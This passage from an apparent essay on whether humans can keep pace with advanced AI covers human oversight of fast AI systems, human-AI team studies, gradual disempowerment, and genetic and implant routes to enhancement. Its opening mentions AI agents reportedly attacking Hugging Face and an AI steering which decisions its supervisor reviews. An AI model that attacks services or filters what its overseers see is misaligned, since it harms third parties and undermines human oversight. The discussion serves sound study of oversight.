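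Enhancement would have to be extraordinary to make much difference. Someone who thought ten times as fast as other people could do a minute's thinking in six seconds, but a machine a thousand times as fast as an unmodified person would do an hour and forty minutes' worth in the same six seconds. Matching the machine's speed would probably require replacing the biological brain with a whole brain emulation.

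A slow decision-maker can still be in charge of fast workers. A company's directors may meet six times a year while its employees make thousands of decisions a day. The difficulty is choosing which decisions to review. If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a supervisor spends five minutes on each one she reviews, she can cover 96 in an eight-hour shift, slightly under 1%. That may be enough if the important decisions reach her and the system waits for her answer. But if the system chooses which 96 she reviews, it largely controls what she finds out.

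Systems also have to be designed to wait for people, because people often investigate only after the damage is done. OpenAI, for example, took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to realise that its own agents were probably behind it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

### What people add to capable AI

If people and machines reliably did better together than machines did alone, institutions would have a practical reason to keep people involved. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether they do by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. The pooled results gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average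 scores in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than the better of the two alone by 0.19, although there were too few results to rule out chance.

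Relative ability mattered more. Where the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding the person cost 0.54. One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks shows the pattern well:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

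In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

Most of this work involved simple classifiers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate the most capable language models and so describe an older kind of collaboration. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when eight outlying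 experiments were excluded.

The newer results are also less encouraging about skilled people. People working with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, beating the person means beating the better of the two, so the large gain in the 2024 analysis may not have carried over to generative AI. Splitting a task into parts was associated with better results, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work and excluded studies that had not been peer reviewed.

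Alpöge and Claude divided their work on the Riemann hypothesis in this way, but dividing the work helps only while there is a part the person can do well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that a human researcher may contribute little independent information if both partners rely on the same literature and assumptions, and warns against keeping a person merely "ceremonially 'in the loop'".

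In chess, the human-computer teams that Vinge had hoped for were for a while stronger than either partner alone. *Cyborg periods*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a stage between human and machine dominance. That stage is over in chess, Go and shogi, where the human contribution is now "negligible to negative". The grandmasters who learned some of AlphaZero's ideas understood chess better as a result, but the program did not need their help.

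However, chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. Most of these experiments also gave people a task whose purpose someone had already chosen, so they provide little evidence about who should choose it. An architect can design a better house than a family could, but the family still has to live in it. An AI might predict the family's wishes more accurately than they could state them, and they could still reasonably want to decide for themselves. People could keep choosing the purpose without being better than AI at anything, provided that their choices are respected.

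### Alternatives to modification

AI systems could translate and act for people who can't keep up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent a person's interests faithfully and fast enough to compete. They also suggest rules requiring AI output in law, science and public administration to be understandable. A tenant's delegate might negotiate a lease with her landlord's delegate in under a second and bring back two versions, one cheaper and the other easier to end. She could choose between them without any change to her brain, but she could not easily tell whether her delegate had turned down a better third version, or whether the company that supplied it also worked for the landlord. A second delegate from a rival company could check the first, though not if both had learned the same faults.

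Institutions could also make machines wait. American stock exchanges already stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 per cent early enough in the day. A machine running 1,000 times faster than a person would have the equivalent of more than ten days to think during such a halt, but it still couldn't trade until people had had a chance to look. A government could similarly require a notice period before new rules take effect, or a human signature before an AI system does something irreversible. But a company that waits for signatures may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows its economy may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more such limits cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They expect limits on AI influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps" and think they would need international agreement.

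Aguirre would rather not build the machines that create the problem. He describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be a very useful tool, such as a program that is brilliant at designing drugs but can do nothing else, or one that answers questions on every subject but acts only when asked. He wants governments to track and cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems, so that the systems don't become too powerful or too fast. He thinks the caps would be enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

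If Aguirre's plan worked, there would be no superintelligence to keep up with and much less reason to modify anyone. Aguirre lists human bioengineering among the technologies that societies have already chosen to limit. His plan depends on political will, which he admits is missing. The distinction between a tool and an agent is also hard to maintain, because people can connect several tools and let them run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already acting with considerable autonomy sixteen months after he published the essay.

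In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, accept that superintelligence is coming but want people to build it jointly with AI. They propose training AI specifically to work with human researchers, from choosing problems and designing tests to running experiments and analysing what went wrong. Each round of research should make both partners more capable and give people another chance to correct its direction. They believe this would be faster and safer than letting AI improve itself.

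Weston and Foerster present no experiment that compares the two approaches, and the pooled evidence on human-AI combinations gives little reason to assume that the joint approach would stay faster once AI became the better researcher. The safety argument doesn't depend on speed, since a person who slows the work down may also stop a mistake. Weston and Foerster want people to remain "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of decisions, yet they expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects and the project to end in a system that can improve itself. The harder problem is that they don't explain what would make people necessary to such a system.

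### When institutions no longer need people

All of these alternatives assume that people will have enough power to insist on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose that power without any AI rebelling. Economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they have needed people. Companies needed workers, whose wages made them customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century. Governments needed taxpayers and officials, and even dictators needed soldiers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

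If AI systems can do people's work more cheaply, companies and governments no longer need people to do it. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Governments can raise money from AI profits, so they have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living. This would increase the state's power over them when they had already lost influence over it because it no longer relied on their taxes.

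In the milder version of this change, people could grow richer for a long time while AI systems make a growing share of the economy's decisions. In the more severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because both could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

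*Gradual Disempowerment* casts doubt on even the least demanding way to take part, which is owning shares in AI companies. Shareholders might keep their property on paper and find that it gives them less and less influence. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The blogger thezvi welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and said he knew of no good solution.

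Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as the driving force and leave out the people who would fight it. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but none that would reverse it. Expectations can also change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect to lose their place to AI may organise, change governments or restrict the technology long before they lose it.

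He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Much therefore depends on when people resist. A strike would achieve little after machines had replaced the strikers, because the employer would no longer need them.

However, many countries pay pensions to retired people and support people who are too disabled to work, though employers need neither group. This is evidence that rights can outlast economic need, but it is not conclusive, because pensioners can vote and have working relatives, and today's workers expect to grow old themselves. These protections have never been tested in an economy that needed almost no human workers.

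### Would an enhanced person be needed?

Enhancement would directly answer this argument only if it made people hard to replace. Suppose an ordinary analyst writes one good report a day and an enhanced analyst writes five. An employer would pay well for the enhancement. But if an AI can write a thousand equally good reports for a few dollars, the employer needs neither analyst. Enhanced people would keep their place in a field for longer because AI would take longer to surpass them, but employers would no longer need them once it did.

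People can still have work to sell when AI is much more productive than they are. If computing power is limited, it makes sense to use it where AI's advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. This principle, comparative advantage, shows that trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough for food and housing. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before it has taken over the last.

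Merging is supposed to avoid the comparison between people and AI by making AI part of the person. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that people would then be "evolving into beings with more abilities rather than being fully replaced", but admits that it is unclear what merging would mean. If the biological part made a merged person's decisions slower or worse, an AI without a biological part would have the advantage, and employers would have the same reason to prefer it as they now have to prefer an AI over an unmodified worker.

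Enhancement could still help people use power while they have it. More intelligent voters and officials might recognise manipulation sooner, check an AI delegate's work more thoroughly, or design laws that would protect people even when their labour was no longer needed. They would not have to outperform machines to do this, and good enough laws could also protect people who had never been enhanced. The benefit would also depend on what enhanced people wanted, since they could use the same abilities to protect only themselves.

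## How far could genetic change raise human intelligence?

Genetics offers the most direct lead on how to raise human intelligence, because people already differ in intelligence and part of the difference comes from their DNA. Geneticists can look for the variants that clever people tend to carry, and then try to give a child more of them, without having to understand how a clever brain works.

### How a polygenic score works

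Ordinary differences in intelligence come from thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. A polygenic score adds up many such effects to predict part of the variation in a trait. To build one, researchers read the DNA of several hundred thousand people at places where people commonly differ, and estimate how strongly each variant goes along with higher or lower test results. A person carries zero, one or two copies of each variant, so the score is a weighted count:

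score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries, and each w is that variant's estimated weight. If three variants had weights of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.15. Real scores include far more variants. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single variant usually shifts a trait by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which is 0.15 points for IQ.

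Researchers judge a score by how much of the variance in a trait it explains. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.316 (the square root of 0.10) with IQ. It predicts any one person's IQ poorly, because among people with identical scores, IQ would still have a standard deviation of 14.2 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

In 2019 the best polygenic scores explained about 5 per cent of the variance in intelligence. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, a study from King's College London, reports a more recent figure of up to 11 per cent for cognitive abilities among unrelated people. But embryos from one couple are siblings, and the scores are worse at predicting differences between siblings. About half of the predictive power in the King's study came from differences between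 families.

Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* says the drop occurs because part of a score's success comes from reflecting a person's ancestry, or the genes of the parents who raised them. Suppose a variant makes adults read more to their children. Children who carry it will tend to do well on tests even if it does nothing in their own brains, because they probably got it from a parent who read to them. Siblings share those parents, so the variant can't help predict which of them will do better. Carmi Lab adds that scores for IQ work considerably worse in people without European ancestry, because most of the volunteers in the original studies had European ancestry.

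One newer commercial score seems to lose less of its predictive power when siblings are compared. Its developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, where it explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in a short reasoning test. The correlation fell only from 0.41 to 0.36 between siblings. After correcting for the crudeness of the test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, the developers put the correlation with underlying ability at about 0.45 between siblings, or 20 per cent of the variance. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability rather than her result on one quick test. But the developers kept their weights and part of their method secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the score to check the figure.

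### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection means choosing which embryo from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to implant, here by polygenic score. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates the score. Compared with choosing an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ points is about

gain = i(n) × r × 15 / √2

Here n is the number of embryos, and i(n) is how many standard deviations above the average the highest of n random draws from a bell curve would lie, on average. The correlation between score and trait is r, which should ideally include only the effect of the child's own genes. Multiplying by 15 converts the result to IQ points. Dividing by √2 accounts for the scores of embryos from the same couple having only half as much variance as those of unrelated people.

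For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. With a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, or about 5 points. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

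Extra embryos soon add little, because each new one is less likely to beat the best so far. With the 10 per cent score, choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds only about 3 IQ points.

The right-hand column matches the assumptions in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which began the serious discussion of these numbers. Their table, as described in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), gives 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. They assumed that genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that selection could use all of that variation. In the formula, this corresponds to a score that explains half of the variance in IQ, far more than any existing score does. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

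Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated how much couples could gain from embryo selection with the scores then available. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real people, then ranked them using a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The top-scoring embryo of ten was predicted to be about 3 IQ points above the average. With five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points. The large difference from Shulman and Bostrom's result comes almost entirely from the quality of the score, since both papers use essentially the same mathematics.

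Individual children would also vary widely around the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ using a score that explained 15 per cent of the variance. The best of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the child's IQ could easily be anywhere between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also tested a score for height, which genetic scores predict much better than IQ, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families, as Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reported, and was shorter than the family average in five.

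Better scores will raise the gain, but researchers disagree about how much. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev bases his estimate on a large sibling study, which found that common variants account for only 14 per cent of the variance in cognitive test results within families. If so, even a perfect score of the present type would add at most about 6 points when selecting from ten embryos. He notes that a person's result typically changes by 8 points when she retakes a test after a month. The commercial score, taken at face value, would yield about 7 points, which is above his limit.

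Much of this disagreement comes from measurement error. If the tests behind Gusev's 14 per cent were as unreliable as UK Biobank's short test, the same correction would raise it to 23 per cent, and the limit to nearly 8 points. Both sides' estimates therefore fall between about 5 and 8 points for the best of ten embryos. Few couples would gain that much, because some embryos fail to implant and some pregnancies miscarry, so the best-scoring embryo often doesn't become a child. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* accounted for these losses in two groups of real IVF patients and found that a theoretical gain of 3 points, using the scores available in 2016, shrank to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

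### What parents could buy

Parents have been able to choose embryos by polygenic score for several years. Genomic Prediction, an American company, was selling scores for disease risk by 2019, and the first child chosen this way was born in 2020. Orchid, a competitor, screens for conditions including schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and cancer. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offered customers predictions of their embryos' intelligence.

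Companies still sell embryo screening mainly as a way to avoid disease. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes scores for 17 diseases and warns that customers can't judge a company's results unless it validates its scores properly and is open about its methods. Gusev shows how a small genetic change can look impressive when companies report it as a reduction in risk. In his simulation, the best of ten embryos would have a body mass index about one point lower. If severe obesity is defined as an index above 40, that one point removes nearly half of the cases, though someone who moves from 41 to 40 is hardly any healthier.

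*Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from models rather than from children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing embryos by their genetic risk of breast cancer with choosing them by the usual visual grading. The two chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in their risk ranking. Nobody can yet measure the effect of polygenic screening on adult intelligence, because the oldest children selected with it are about six.

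None of these services would produce a person who could keep up with a superintelligence. A gain of 7 IQ points would move an average child from the 50th to about the 68th percentile, well within the existing human range. Claims of larger gains depend on methods that no clinic offers.

### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

Ordinary selection is weak because it happens only once per generation. Iterated embryo selection would repeat it many times before anyone was born. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman described the idea in 2009 and later developed it with Bostrom. Shulman worked on their paper while at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

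A laboratory would score a group of embryos and keep those with the highest scores. It would take stem cells from them, turn these into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make new embryos, then repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less, whereas a human generation takes at least two decades. If each round added 5 IQ points, ten rounds would add 50 in about five years. The true figure would be lower because selection reduces genetic variation. Once every embryo in the group carries the favourable variant at some place in the genome, selection can't produce further gains there.

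The missing step is turning human stem cells into healthy eggs and sperm. Biologists have made eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells and bred mice from them, but no laboratory has produced a child this way. Branwen guessed that the whole process would take more than ten years to develop and that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. High costs would encourage a laboratory to sell the same line of embryos to many customers, who would be raising children only distantly related to them. The laboratory would also have to start with many donors, because inbreeding would otherwise give embryos two copies of genetic variants that are harmful only when a person has both.

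Chromosome selection would raise intelligence more in a single generation than embryo selection. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes and pass on one of each pair, usually as a mixture of the two. An embryo therefore inherits some favorable chromosomes and some unfavorable ones. Suppose two chromosomes are worth +3 and −2 in one embryo, and −1 and +4 in its sibling. Choosing the better embryo gives a total of 3, but taking the better version of each chromosome would give 7.

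Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes. If all the chromosomes mattered equally and a laboratory could take the better one of every pair from both parents, the child's polygenic score would rise by about 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for choosing the best of ten embryos. If the score explained 10 per cent of the variance in intelligence, the gain would be about 18 IQ points. Branwen's estimate of about two standard deviations, or 30 points, is consistent with a score that explains about a third of the variance. But nobody knows how to select chromosomes this way, since current methods of reading the DNA in an egg or sperm destroy the cell, and no one can assemble a human genome from chosen chromosomes.

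### Editing an embryo at many sites

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents or donors carry, whereas editing could put a favourable variant into any embryo. Visscher and colleagues made the first detailed estimate of what editing many variants at once might achieve, though they modelled diseases and blood measurements rather than intelligence.

One study estimated the disease risk for an average embryo after up to ten edits, assuming that the variants earlier studies had linked to each disease actually cause it. The estimated lifetime risk of coronary artery disease fell from 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and that of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The risk of major depression fell less, from 15 per cent to 9 per cent. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about five standard deviations. The biggest effects came from rare, strongly protective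 variants, which could benefit almost every embryo because hardly anyone already has them.

No such shortcut is known for intelligence. If the best available variants each added 0.15 IQ points per copy, changing both copies would add 0.3 points, and ten such edits would add 3. Raising an embryo's IQ by 105 points, or seven standard deviations, would take at least 350 such edits, all of them correct. Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of sites may become technically possible in about thirty years. They cite engineered versions of CRISPR, the most widely used editing tool, that can already make dozens of separate edits.

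Editing also requires more knowledge than selection does. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a variant with no effect of its own can appear in a score because it sits beside one that affects the brain. Selecting an embryo with the first variant usually brings its neighbour too, but editing only the first achieves nothing. Researchers have identified the causal variants behind very few of the associations they have found. For a trait such as IQ, getting five out of ten variants wrong would halve the gain if all ten had equal effects. The wrong edits might also do harm elsewhere in the body.

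Each additional edit is also another chance to damage DNA in the wrong place. Visscher and colleagues found that if such errors were frequent and each did moderate harm, edited people would be substantially less healthy and fertile. A reply in the same issue, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), argued that the risks were considerable and the benefits uncertain. This objection is even stronger for intelligence, because each edit is as dangerous as one against heart disease but has a much smaller benefit. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* attacked the Visscher paper as eugenics and noted that many countries prohibit such editing. Nature's *We need to talk about human genome editing* (2025) took the paper's forecast more seriously and called on societies to use the coming decades to prepare.

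Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, from backers including Sam Altman. The company says it aims to prevent inherited disease. Many of those diseases come from a fault in a single gene, so success would bring better editing tools but would not show how to make hundreds of edits to raise intelligence.

### Editing the brains of adults

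Pearce preferred somatic editing because it could help people who are already alive, but it would have to change the DNA of brain cells one at a time. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, behind a barrier that keeps most large molecules out. An edit to a single-cell embryo, by contrast, reaches the whole body.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists limits on what editing genes in an adult's brain could achieve, even if delivery succeeded. Many genes that build the brain have their effect before adulthood, and the periods in which children learn most easily have passed. Some cells would never receive the edits, and the editing tools would damage others. Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who campaigns for this kind of work, gives an "optimistic ceiling" of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

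No experiment supports this number, and nobody has yet raised a healthy adult's intelligence by editing genes. Benson-Tilsen jokes that the figures in his summary table are made up. The weights in a polygenic score come from people who had their variants from conception, so they measure a variant's effect over a whole childhood, not the effect of introducing it at age forty. If most variants act by shaping how the brain grows, the largest possible gain from editing an adult's genes could be close to zero.

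### The target of seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen believes that people today will not work out in time how to build advanced AI safely, and he wants to create many people who are seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. About one person in a trillion would naturally be that far above average, so there has probably never been one. He sees germline engineering as "the way that will work".

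He estimates that a laboratory with strong selection methods could produce a genome ten standard deviations above the average on the polygenic score. Intelligence would rise by less, because the score predicts it imperfectly. The score he cites explains a little over 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. He rounds this down to one ninth, takes the square root to get one third, and multiplies that by ten to get a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

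That is less than half of his target, and the result depends heavily on how well the score works within families:

| Score | Variance explained | Gain from 10 SD of selection |
|---|---|---|
| A 12% score that loses half its power between siblings | 6% | 2.4 SD (37 points) |
| Benson-Tilsen's assumption | 11% | 3.3 SD (50 points) |
| The commercial score, after correction | 20% | 4.5 SD (68 points) |
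| The score needed to reach his target | 49% | 7 SD (105 points) |

A laboratory using Benson-Tilsen's weaker score could still reach the target, but it would need 21 standard deviations of selection instead of ten.

A laboratory would then have to turn the chosen genome into a baby. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm each have a distinctive pattern of these marks. Cells that have spent months in a dish generally have the wrong pattern, and an embryo made from them may die or develop abnormally. Benson-Tilsen calls correcting these epigenetic marks the main bottleneck and says the problem remains unsolved. Using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the right marks, might avoid it.

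### Would the gains keep adding up?

An increase of ten standard deviations in intelligence could come from ordinary genetic variants. If intelligence depended on 1,000 places in the genome, each with a helpful and an unhelpful variant that were equally common and had equal effects, everyone would carry 2,000 copies, one from each parent at each place. The average person would have 1,000 helpful copies, and the standard deviation would be about 22. Someone ten standard deviations above the average would have about 1,224 helpful copies, still well short of the maximum of 2,000. Her genome would be a new combination of variants that millions of other people also carry.

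Whether such a combination would work depends on whether the variants' effects still add up. They roughly do within the range of existing people, which is why simple weighted sums can predict traits. Farm animals provide some evidence about larger changes. Breeders have produced meat chickens far larger than any bird in the original flocks, so effects can keep adding up well beyond the starting range. But many of these chickens have weak legs and failing hearts. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive.

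Side effects grow with the gain in intelligence. Carmi Lab notes that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a greater risk of anorexia and autism. For an embryo chosen from ten, the added risk is negligible. But if the score for intelligence had a correlation of just 0.1 with the score for some disorder, ten standard deviations of selection on intelligence would raise the disorder score by one standard deviation. Branwen proposes scoring embryos on many traits at once, which could prevent this where the links are known, though the gain in intelligence would be somewhat smaller. He also notes that many variants linked to intelligence are linked to better health, so not every side effect would be bad.

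The weights may also contain errors that only strong selection would expose. Gusev describes a result from UK Biobank in which genetic effects on a person's own intelligence had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects linked to the parents' genes. One would expect a positive correlation, because variants that make children cleverer should also make their parents cleverer and so improve the home. He suspects that the negative result comes from unidentified distortions in the studies rather than from variants that really work in opposite directions. Such distortions would matter little when choosing between two siblings, but much more after ten rounds of selection based on the same flawed weights.

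Selection also depends on what the tests measure. An IQ seven standard deviations above the mean would be 205, far above that of anyone in the few thousand people test makers use to calibrate a test. A polygenic score trained on a short 13-question test predicts performance on that test, which depends on reasoning but also on speed, familiarity with puzzles and effort. In ordinary people these go together well enough for the result to be useful, but extreme selection could increase the others more than reasoning. Benson-Tilsen accepts that IQ is "a very imperfect but measurable" stand-in for the wisdom, creativity and philosophical ability he wants.

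### Algernon's law

If more intelligence is useful and so many helpful variants already exist, why hasn't evolution spread them to everyone? One proposed answer is Algernon's law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence doesn't last. As Benson-Tilsen states it, any change to the human brain that evolution could have made but didn't must be neutral or harmful for reproduction. A simple change that makes people cleverer should therefore have a hidden drawback, unless evolution could not have reached it. Pearce's example of the mice that learned better but seemed to feel more pain fits this pattern.

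The principle allows several exceptions. Evolution favors traits that lead to more surviving children, which may not include mathematical ability, so some drawbacks that it selected against might be acceptable to people today. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous during a famine, but it would be little trouble to someone with plenty of food. A larger head is less dangerous at birth when surgeons can perform a caesarean section.

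Evolution is also slow to remove small defects. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection barely affects a variant that reduces the number of surviving children by one part in ten thousand. Everyone therefore carries many slightly harmful variants, and removing them might improve the brain without hidden drawbacks. Natural selection has also never acted on a person with nearly all the helpful variants, because reproduction reshuffles them in each generation and the combination is too rare to occur by chance.

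These exceptions to Algernon's law are more likely to apply to rare, slightly damaging variants than to common ones, which have had thousands of generations to spread or disappear. If a common variant improves intelligence and still hasn't spread, it may do harm in other ways. Visscher and colleagues suggest that some variants that raise the risk of disease remain common because they are useful at another stage of life or in another type of cell. Current polygenic scores consist mostly of common variants, the group for which Algernon's law gives more reason to worry.

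### New concepts or faster use of old ones

If all of this worked and someone grew up with an IQ far above any on record, she would probably learn faster, keep more of a problem in mind at once and notice connections that others miss. This would help a great deal with truths that are hard to understand only because they are long, such as the ten-million-line proof.

It is less clear that a genetically enhanced person could form a concept that no other human could. Differences in what people understand today don't settle the question, because a student who never becomes comfortable with abstract algebra may lack only a good teacher. If David Deutsch is right that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained, higher intelligence would only let them understand things faster and more easily.

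If McGinn is right, genetic selection has a more basic problem. Researchers find the variants in a polygenic score by comparing people, so the score can include only DNA that differs from person to person. A limit that all humans share would come from DNA that all humans share, and comparing people could not reveal it. Such limits can change, since genetic changes must have given humans abilities that other apes lack. But most of those changes are now the same in everybody, so a polygenic score would not include them.

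Selection could still accidentally take people past a limit that all humans share, if enough extra memory or speed produced a new kind of thinking, but nobody could predict this from the score. A particular concept that humans lack might require genes that no human has ever carried, and none of the seven billion "natural experiments" that Benson-Tilsen hopes to copy is a person who has that concept.

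## Could a brain implant widen what a person can understand?

Unlike genetic selection, an implant could in principle give a living adult's brain something no human brain has had. So far engineers have mostly built implants that read signals from paralysed people's brains, which is much easier than adding to what a person can understand.

### Reading and writing neural signals

A neuron signals by firing, a sudden change in voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A metal contact, or electrode, can pick up the change if it lies within about a tenth of a millimetre. A brain-computer interface counts how often the neurons near each electrode fire, and software called a decoder turns the counts into a command. In a simple decoder for a computer cursor, the speed to the right is a weighted sum:

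speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is how far the firing rate at one electrode is above or below its resting level, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, engineers ask the user to try to follow a moving target. Neurons that fire faster when the user tries to move right get positive weights, and neurons that fire more slowly get negative ones. Newer decoders use neural networks, but they also learn from examples in which the engineers know what the user was trying to do.

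Speech decoders read activity in the part of the brain that controls the mouth and throat. A person who can't pronounce a "p" still produces the brain activity for it when they try, as a surgeon explains in News India Times' *She lost her voice*. The decoder identifies the attempted sounds, and a language model assembles them into likely words and sentences. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* reports that most systems use these two stages, and introduces a single network that turns brain activity directly into sentences.

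A device writes to the brain by sending a small pulse of current through an electrode, which makes the surrounding neurons fire. This method is crude, because it sets off many neurons at once regardless of what each was doing, but it can still produce useful sensations. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever his robotic hand gripped something, and his median time on a grasping task fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. That year Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters made of spots of light.

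### What implants could do by the end of 2026

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The company had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when American regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval. The implant remains experimental, as Silverman noted in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

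Many electrodes didn't work in Neuralink's first two recipients. In the first, Noland Arbaugh, 80 to 85 per cent failed, and Musk estimated that about 400 were giving signals in the second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink made changes after threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain, and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

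Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The user clicks on target squares in a grid, and the usual formula is:

rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / time

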